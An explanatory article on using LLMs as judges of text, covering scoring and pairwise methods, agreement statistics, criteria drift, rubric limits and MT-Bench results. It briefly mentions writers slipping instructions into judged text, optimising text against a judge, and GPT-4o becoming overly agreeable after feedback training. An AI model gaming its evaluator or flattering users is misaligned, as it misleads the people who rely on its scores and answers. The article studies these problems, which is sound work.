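# Using AI Systems for Subjective Decisions at Scale: What LLM Judges of Text Can and Cannot Do

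## What an LLM judge is and why people use one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to score, compare or rank pieces of text. The text is very often the output of another language model, but it might also be a student's essay, a summary of a patient's records or a research paper. The best-known early evidence that this can work came from the 2023 MT-Bench study, which found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other.

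People use LLM judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and there is now far more text to judge than anyone will pay people to read. How useful an LLM judge is depends on whether it agrees with people, gives the same verdict when it judges the same text again, and resists writers' attempts to fool it. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### What goes in and what comes out

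*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function with four inputs: the text, the type of evaluation (scoring one text, comparing two, or ranking a whole list), the criteria (called a rubric when written as a list), and sometimes a reference, which is a good answer to compare the text with. The judge returns a result and, if the designer asks for them, an explanation and advice on improving the text.

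An LLM judge needs no special machinery. As *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the text is joined to a context that holds the instructions, and the model generates what comes next. The model might write "Score: 7", and an ordinary program then extracts the number. Because the model receives the instructions and the text as one stream of words, a writer can try to slip instructions into the text.

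*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset of questions about EU financial regulation, uses a typical setup. Each judge receives a question, the regulator's official answer, a candidate answer, and a rubric covering accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. For each criterion, it must return one sentence of reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 5. Other designers match the human evaluators' task as closely as they can. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave their judge the same patient notes, summary and nine-part rubric that physicians had used.

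### The same text, scored, compared and put to a panel

Suppose a local newspaper asks its readers for very short arguments and gets this one:

> The town library should open on Sundays. Sunday is the only free day for many people with jobs, and heating an empty building costs money too.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees only this text and gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) provides a bare template with instructions to act as an expert evaluator, analyze the text step by step, and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. If the criterion is persuasiveness, the judge might comment on the heating point and then give a 7. Only the rubric defines what a 7 means, and a vague rubric leaves that to the model.

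Pairwise comparison puts a second text beside the first:

> The town library should open on Sundays. A library is the heart of a town, and no heart takes a day off.

Now the judge picks the more persuasive of the two texts instead of giving a score. The designer has to decide how to handle ties. Gu and colleagues describe versions that force a choice, allow a tie, or distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones.

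A panel combines the verdicts of several judges on the same text. If three judges score the first argument 7, 8 and 5, the panel's score is the mean, 6.7. If two of the three pick the first argument over the second, the first wins by majority. *FinRegQA-EU* averages the scores of three judges. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a majority vote of five judges after each has seen the others' verdicts.

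Li and colleagues warn that a judge's scores often contradict its comparisons. A judge can give one text a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. It can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Researchers disagree about whether to score texts or compare them in pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* uses scores, partly because the order of two texts can sway a comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence for comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. They had an LLM write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to score some answers against expert rubrics and compare others in pairs. Rankings from the comparisons followed the intended order closely (an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match), while rankings from the rubric scores hardly did (0.150). Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92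 minutes each, against 4.73 for a rubric score. Comparisons also did better than scores when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

However, the same researchers found that the better answers tended to be longer. After regenerating the weaker answers so that these tended to be longer instead, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. This estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but it is also very easy to see when two documents are side by side. Rubric scores have faults, but they record which criterion a text failed on, which a bare preference doesn't.

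### From verdicts to a ranking

A pile of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking. Counting wins works if every text meets every other, but that takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, or 4,950 for 100 texts. With fewer pairings, some texts will have had easier opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each text a strength, s, and sets

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

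A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose A wins three of its four comparisons with B, and B wins two of its three with C. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. With those strengths, A would be expected to beat C six times in seven, though nobody has compared those two. This prediction assumes that a single number can measure quality. Circular verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, suggest that it may not.

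Yang and colleagues rank their legal answers this way. Zhao and colleagues do the same for chatbots and also use Elo ratings, the running scores used in chess. To reduce the number of comparisons, they use a Swiss tournament, in which each of n contestants meets only about log₂ n others of similar rank. With 100 contestants, each meets seven opponents, which takes 350 pairings instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

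### What makes a decision subjective

A decision is subjective, in the sense that matters for LLM judges, when competent people can disagree about it without either having made a mistake. Whether an essay is persuasive is subjective in this sense. One reader may prefer an argument about heating because it meets an objection about cost, while another finds a line about the heart more moving, and both may have read carefully and applied the same rubric. By contrast, if two graders disagree about whether an answer gives the right date for the Battle of Hastings, one of them has made a mistake.

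Using an LLM judge looks fairly safe when answers can be checked. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students compared models' answers with known correct ones, producing 10,800 annotations. The students agreed closely with one another, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with an LLM judge. Automation looks less safe when the grading rules don't settle the answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation did not address a point and three examiners split over the same answer. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Someone who saw only the judges' scores would not have known that there was a second reasonable view.

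Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question is subjective, since people also make mistakes. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of the 882 papers analysed. Some of that disagreement must be error, such as a tired reviewer missing a flaw. But they judged that many of the papers "could genuinely have gone either way", and the figure drops to 16% if near misses count as agreement. Most decisions that people want to automate also mix factual and subjective questions. An essay grade, for example, covers dates and spelling as well as persuasive force.

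### Volume, cost and speed

NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and needed more than 8,000 reviewers. Human review is even harder to scale in model development, because engineers want new evaluations whenever they change something. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* says medical researchers turned to LLM judges because expert review, though still the standard, can't keep up with the outputs.

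Expert time is especially expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. Lawyers took about 242 hours to make the 3,069 judgements in *JudgmentBench*. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement, though much of the work was unpaid. In Croxford and colleagues' hospital study, a physician needed around 600 seconds to evaluate one summary, while the best LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents.

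LLM labels cost far less than human ones even where human labour is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling TikTok comments for hate speech cost 8.3 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports that an LLM judge worked about 15 times faster than human annotators on 522 customer-support cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put the price of current models at roughly 40 cents to 4 dollars per thousand verdicts, where a verdict covers one text on one criterion. They also tested "decision models", stripped-down judges that return probabilities and no explanation. One of these cost little more than a cent per thousand verdicts.

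These comparisons slightly overstate the savings from using an LLM judge. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers excluded unreliable workers. It gives no figure for LLMs, because the price a company charges for a model is not what the model costs to run. Checking an LLM judge can also require paying for human scoring. Croxford and colleagues could tell that their judge was good only because seven physicians had already scored the summaries by hand. Still, if the difference is tenfold or a hundredfold, LLM judges would remain cheaper even after large corrections.

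### Why not use a simpler program?

Automatic scoring of text is older than LLMs. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced *BLEU* as a quick substitute for human evaluation of machine translation, which they said could take months. BLEU measures what share of a translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of those shares and penalises translations that are too short. ROUGE, a family of similar measures for summaries, includes one based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

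Papineni (2002) had already identified the main difficulty in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, which is that many correct translations differ in their words and word order. The problem is much worse in open conversation. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests going to see a movie, and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot that answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" has given a sensible reply but gets a BLEU score of 0. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap measure had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings, and on technical support chats none had a significant correlation. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95.

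Later work mostly agrees. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), every correlation between word overlap and human judgement was below 0.2. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, finds that BLEU and ROUGE often track human preferences weakly, even where LLM judges do well. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that no traditional metric came close to LLM judges at grading answers to statistics problems.

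*BenGER* (2026), however, reports correlations with human grades of 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE on 45 answers to German law problems. The human graders also marked against a reference solution, so some match is unsurprising. Word overlap works when a reference exists and good answers resemble it, but there is no single reference argument for, say, opening a library on Sundays.

### Human graders get tired

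The human standard is also less reliable than it looks. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied records from Canvas, the grading software at a large American university. Work graded 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces and drew harsher comments. Students also asked for regrades more often when their work was graded late, even after allowing for the score. This suggests that the grading got worse, rather than that graders simply got better at spotting mistakes with practice. Canvas sorts students by surname by default, so the same students are harmed each time. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) gives the resulting gap between the two ends of the alphabet as 0.6 points out of 100.

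The researchers suspect fatigue but haven't shown it. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* provides a little more evidence, finding that professional test raters on evening shifts were slightly less accurate, though their shifts were also shorter and gave them less practice. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* notes that raters struggle to stay consistent even with a carefully built rubric. An LLM doesn't tire between the first essay and the sixtieth, but it may be inconsistent in other ways, as the circular verdicts suggest. Human inconsistency is therefore more a reason not to trust people blindly than a reason to trust an LLM.

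### Where people use them

LLM judges are most familiar from benchmarks, where a judge scores the answers of many models to rank them. Their most consequential use is probably in training, where a developer can reward a model for outputs that a judge scores highly, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. Schools, peer reviewers and contests have begun to use LLM judges too. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that training rewards and educational grading both need pointwise scores, because both depend on how good a single answer is, not just on whether it beat another.

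Another use is triage, in which a cheap judge handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with a decision model in front of an LLM judge and found that it mostly saved money. Even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the two tended to be wrong about the same texts.

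### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to check a judge against a person is the agreement rate, the share of items on which both give the same verdict. Suppose a judge and a person each compare the same 100 pairs of essays, with these results:

| | Person picks first | Person picks second |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks first | 60 | 10 |
| Judge picks second | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so the agreement rate is 0.80. But both pick the first essay 70% of the time, and two people flipping coins weighted that way would often agree by luck. They would both land on "first" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both on "second" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the pair actually covered:

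kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters a lot when one answer is much more common than the other. If both had picked the first essay 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa slightly below zero. A program that always answered "first" would agree with this person on 70 pairs out of 100 and have a kappa of exactly 0.

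Real figures show the same thing. Two annotators in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) agreed on 414 of 500 sentences, or 83%, with a kappa of 0.66. The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, but their kappa was only about 0.34, because most papers get rejected and committees deciding at random would have agreed on about 65%.

LLM judges and human experts can agree closely when the task is well defined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). It is harder to predict which qualities they will disagree about. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* had a judge and a senior eye doctor rate answers to patients' questions, and kappa was 0.788 for accuracy, 0.436 for completeness and 0.791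 for empathy. The low figure for completeness might be expected if "complete" is a matter of opinion, but empathy sounds even more subjective, and agreement on it was about as high as on accuracy.

Many studies report correlation instead of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that correlation measures whether a judge puts texts in the same order as the experts, while agreement measures whether it gives them the same labels. A judge that always scores two points above the teacher has a perfect correlation and an agreement rate of zero. Its scores can be used to rank essays but not to decide who passes, because it could pass essays the teacher would fail.

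### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same text. Validity is how well its score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A program that grades essays by counting their words is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of persuasiveness.

Agreement among several judges doesn't establish validity either, because the judges can share a standard that differs from people's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small LLM judges with human ratings. The judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with people's, and both judges scored too generously.

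A judge's validity is harder to check for persuasiveness than for a date, because persuasiveness has no answer key. Researchers instead compare the judge's choices with those of people, who disagree among themselves. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. A judge that matched lawyers at that rate might be doing about as well as a lawyer, or it might be picking the longer document, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

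## Arguments that subjective judgement is hard to automate

There are four main arguments against handing subjective judgements to an LLM. There may be no single right answer for it to predict. People's criteria are partly unstated and change as they read. A rubric includes only what somebody managed to write down. And a measure tends to stop working once writers gain from scoring well on it. Most of these arguments apply to human judges too, so they are better reasons to distrust any single judge than to prefer a human one.

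### There may be no single right answer

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist or political language, have no single correct label because people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Better instructions and shorter sessions can reduce careless disagreement, but researchers can learn something about the readers from the disagreement that remains. Yet a common practice in machine learning is to keep only the majority's label, which makes sense for checking a date but much less sense for judging persuasiveness.

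Agreement rates can hide this problem. Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on every pair of essays. Two random readers agree if both side with the majority (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both side with the minority (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so they agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. That is eight percentage points higher than the agreement between two readers, even though the judge's verdicts don't show that 40% of readers disagree with them.

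Suppose a judge always picks the more popular of two essays. If a share p of readers prefers that essay, the judge agrees with a random reader at rate p, and two random readers agree with each other at rate p² + (1 − p)². The difference, (1 − p)(2p − 1), is positive whenever p is between a half and 1. It is largest when readers split 75 to 25, where the judge agrees with a reader 75% of the time and two readers agree 62.5% of the time. So a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may simply be good at guessing the popular choice. If readers split 60 to 40, a judge that reproduced that split by picking the popular essay at random 60% of the time would agree with a reader only 52% of the time.

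We also can't tell from the 60% figure who the dissenters are. If different readers dissent on each pair, the judge will agree with each reader about 60% of the time in the long run. But if the same readers dissent every time, perhaps because they can't stand sentimental metaphors, the judge will always agree with three readers in five and never with the other two. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, 52% between readers and 60% with the judge.

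How much this matters depends on the decision. Many decisions need only a usable average. A newspaper with room for one letter about the library can reasonably print the one that most readers prefer, and a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot may only want to know which one most users like. The argument is much stronger when the minority also has a legitimate claim, as with the Thai bar exam answer that had two defensible readings. The judge's high agreement with the majority doesn't make up for the marks a candidate loses there.

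Suppose readers split 60/40 on each of a thousand pairs of texts. Any judge who must name a winner, human or LLM, hides the minority's view of that pair. But if a different, randomly chosen reader judges each pair, about 400 verdicts will match the minority's preference, while a model that always follows the majority will produce none. Choosing readers at random is not obviously fairer to any particular writer, since the verdict then depends on chance. But a writer whom one magazine rejects can try another, and that helps less if both magazines use the same model. A judge could instead report an estimated split, though only tests on contested texts can show how well LLMs do that.

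### Criteria change as people read

A designer who wants an LLM to apply someone's standards must first find out what those standards are. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool for this called EvalGen and watched people use it. GPT-4 reads the user's prompt and suggests pass-or-fail criteria, which the user can edit. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions to an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks by failing the bad outputs and passing the good ones.

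Letting a person choose the criteria helped in a trial on product descriptions. EvalGen, which allows this, caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while a fully automatic system caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, however, the two systems performed equally, and each caught only a third of the bad summaries.

Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. All but one worked on the task provided, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered their criteria by grading, which they call "criteria drift". Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by failing any output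 that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a judge fitted to those grades would apply a standard that the participant had already given up.

Participants didn't put some of their criteria into words. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another meant that it should extract Nike and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second person. More grading wouldn't have helped, because every candidate check had the same fault. Participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

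The study was small, its sessions were short, and its task, picking names out of tweets, was hardly a matter of taste. If people's criteria shift even on that task, they probably shift more when people judge persuasiveness. But some of the shifting may just come from people finding gaps in a vague instruction. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw and new outputs keep arriving, but nobody graded for long enough to test this.

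Later studies found similar behaviour on a wider range of tasks. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues asked 12 practitioners to refine an LLM's scores for essays, job applications, patients or products. They too discovered criteria as they worked, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Another knew that a score was wrong but not how to phrase the correction. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts found that they disagreed with an LLM judge when they saw its scores beside the chatbot answers. Zahra Ashktorab of IBM Research told the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab that users of another tool, MetricMate, also changed their criteria as they saw more outputs.

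It isn't clear that the criteria people write after seeing answers are better than the ones they write before. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024), five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for chatbot answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers. Some additions were clearly useful. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them, and it would be hard to list every bad diet in advance. But the experts also began asking for features that the answers happened to contain. None of them had written a criterion about visual formatting beforehand. After reading neatly formatted answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 formatting criteria each, and the maths teachers wrote 1.8.

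Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether criteria drift is real discovery or a kind of overfitting to the examples. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs later if the budget allows. Shankar and colleagues recommend grading outputs and revising criteria together. A judge built from the early rubric is out of date if drift is discovery, but the later rubric may be worse if drift comes from anchoring on a few examples. Neither study tested which criteria lead to better verdicts.

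### Standards also move over months

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

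A simple model explains how both can happen. Suppose an editor rates two letters 6 and 4, and prints only letters rated 5 or higher. She prints the first. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both but still thinks the first is better. Chen and colleagues saw the same increase among individual voters, identified by network address, so changes in who voted can't explain all of it. The increase also persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, though without the text itself they couldn't rule out subtler changes. They also couldn't tell whether people had raised their thresholds or were reading more closely.

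A pass mark learned from 2023 votes would therefore have been too lenient by 2024, while a ranking would have remained more accurate. Designers can partly fix this problem. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the general drift and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

People also change their ratings of a single text. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and the scientists did not clearly change how much weight they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity.

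Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM judge to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more than that, so the selection showed no improvement relative to it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest real gain, but the result shows how easily a developer could mistake a change in the raters for a better system.

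People sometimes change their ratings because they have learned something new, not because they are unreliable. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers and then rated them again about 44 hours later. Some revised their ratings after cooking a suggested recipe or running the code. They had learned something about the answer that no judge, human or machine, could learn just from reading it.

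### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric is supposed to turn an implicit sense of quality into a procedure that others can repeat. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says its criteria should be explicit, organised, separate from one another and possible to check independently. These properties make a rubric useful to an LLM judge, but they also limit what it can contain. Suppose the newspaper's rubric for a persuasive letter has three requirements: make a proposal, give a reason and answer an objection. This letter meets all three:

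> The town library should open on Sundays. Some people are free on Sundays. It would cost money, but the cost would be acceptable.

If an editor's rubric requires a letter to answer an objection, a dull letter could meet that requirement and persuade almost nobody. The editor could add a rule that the answer must include evidence, but someone could then write an equally dull letter with weak evidence. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) uses Messick's term "construct underrepresentation" for this problem. Any finite list of criteria will leave out part of the quality it stands for, and the best creative work may be good in a way that nobody anticipated. The same paper claims that no combination of sub-scores can reproduce an overall judgement. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study gave overall ratings that closely tracked a weighted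 sum of their scores on eight criteria. A rubric that works well for ordinary texts might still fail on exceptional ones.

Human judges also lose information when they score with a rubric. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared classroom activities written by several AI systems. An LLM judge found differences of less than 7% of the scale between systems and gave every system nearly full marks on several criteria. Human numerical ratings were also inconclusive, although teachers' comments distinguished the activities more clearly. This suggests that the information was lost more because of the rubric, or numerical scoring in general, than because of the LLM.

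Making the rules stricter can even make things worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how a research team at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked hard to get its coders to agree, and succeeded, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama full of fights. Few viewers would have recognised what the coders were measuring as violence.

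Rubrics can also fail to determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options and mentions their cost. Answer B recommends one option and is shorter. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four virtues but no weights. If A's virtues are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A judge that picks a winner here has added a value judgement that isn't in the rubric. The paper calls this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't disclose the addition.

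In one test, six open-weight models received the exact results on each criterion and were told not to name a winner when each answer had an advantage. They still named one in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 such cases. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the texts themselves and had no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating the assumption this required in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but a model can't work out the right trade-off by reasoning if nobody has chosen one.

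Even people who agreed on the trade-offs would still sometimes disagree, because they can score the same text differently on the same criteria. Pan and colleagues took people's scores on separate criteria and applied a rule that chose a text only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores, but in 28.8% of comparisons when it used the average of other people's scores for the same texts.

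### When the measure becomes a target

The arguments so far apply even if the writers don't know or care how the judge works. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies when they do. Zhang and colleagues state it as "a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target".

Suppose the newspaper receives 100 letters, 50 of them well argued. Forty of the well-argued letters answer an objection, and so do ten of the others. A letter that answers an objection therefore has a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of being well argued, so the editor can sensibly use this as a sign of quality. Then the newspaper announces that it will favour letters that answer an objection, and every writer adds a sentence saying that the cost would be acceptable. All 100 letters now meet the criterion, so a letter that meets it has only a 50% chance of being well argued, and a judge that applies the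 criterion perfectly does no better than picking letters at random.

Some of the trouble appears even if nobody tries to fool the judge. Suppose each score is a text's quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of a top text's lead over the mean score will then be error. Picking the best of a thousand texts instead of the best of ten brings in more error, but also more quality. So selection alone makes the winners worse than their scores suggest, but not bad. The serious damage comes when writers can raise the error more easily than the quality, for example by adding an empty sentence about cost.

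A writer can use empty tricks without being dishonest, and a model that learns from a judge's scores can pick them up in the same way. Experiments on optimising text for a judge can measure how quickly this happens. Human approval is open to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that became too eager to agree with users after OpenAI updated it using their feedback.

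LLM judges are easier to exploit than human editors in two ways. A writer with access to the same model can test thousands of versions of a text before submitting one, but no human editor would tolerate reading that many. And a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them, whereas different editors have different weaknesses. Goodhart's law matters much less when writers get no feedback and have nothing to gain, as when a hospital uses an LLM judge to check old records.

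### Can people inspect and challenge the judge?

The strongest reply to these arguments is that people can read and dispute a written rubric, which they can't do with an editor's instincts. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that anyone using an LLM judge should document the quality they want to measure, how they turned it into criteria, and the limits of those criteria. A writer could then object that the criterion "answers an objection" is a poor measure of persuasiveness, and the newspaper could change the rule for everyone.

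In an example from Chopra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave two simulated disaster victims the same top score for severity, though clinicians had rated one of them 4 out of 4 and the other only 2. A clinician who sees just the scores can't tell what went wrong. Chopra and colleagues' tool, Attune, compares the cases with one another, derives criteria and scoring rules from the comparisons, and lets the user edit them before it scores everything again. This also helps when people haven't stated their criteria, since they may find it easier to correct a proposed rule than to write one from scratch.

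Reading a judge's rubric doesn't show whether the judge follows it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Their judge was a small, older model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so these rates are a poor guide to the best current judges. Still, anyone can run the same test on an LLM thousands of times, which would be hard to do with a teacher.

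Publishing the rubric lets honest writers challenge it, but also shows others what to imitate. Keeping it secret makes it harder to exploit, but removes much of the advantage a written rubric has over an editor's instincts, because writers can no longer challenge it.

We can't tell from argument alone how large any of these problems is for a particular use. If readers split 95 to 5, a judge that follows the majority will disappoint one reader in twenty, and few people would mind. If they split 60 to 40, it will disappoint two in five, perhaps the same people every time. For the newspaper's letters, we would need data on how closely readers agree, how often the rubric prefers the duller letter, and how much effort it takes to fool the judge.

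## Studies comparing LLM judges with human verdicts

The best LLM judges agree closely with people when every criterion is a clear pass or fail. They agree less well on essay marks, and most models do little better than chance at picking the research proposal that experts preferred. But a judge that is often wrong about single texts can still correctly rank the systems that wrote them, so how much agreement a user needs depends on the decision.

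In these studies, people and an LLM judge rate the same texts, and researchers measure how often the judge matches a person. Ideally they also measure how often two people match each other, because the judge's agreement rate means little without that comparison. An agreement rate of 66% would be poor for spotting spelling mistakes, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the majority of their colleagues about that often. Agreement rates also depend on how hard the texts are to tell apart and how the researchers treat ties.

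### GPT-4 and the 80% figure

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known figure, an agreement rate of over 80% between GPT-4 and people. They wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, role play, maths and coding. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs, with the people casting about 3,000 votes.

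On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%, though chance agreement also falls, from 50% to 33%. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie. The 85% therefore also excludes cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself. Excluding ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people.

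Leaving out ties makes weak judges look better than they are. The researchers also tested three judges on 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the visitors 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, GPT-4 matched them 64% of the time, but Claude and GPT-3.5 only 53% and 54%. Those two looked nearly as good as GPT-4 in the first calculation because it excluded the many pairs on which they gave no consistent verdict.

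GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. A judge can get such a lead just by siding with the majority, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged better than a person. If two people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a random person between 81% and 89% of the time. The figure would be 81% if people split evenly on some pairs of answers and agreed completely on the rest, and 89% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Either way, GPT-4 was close to the highest rate any judge could reach.

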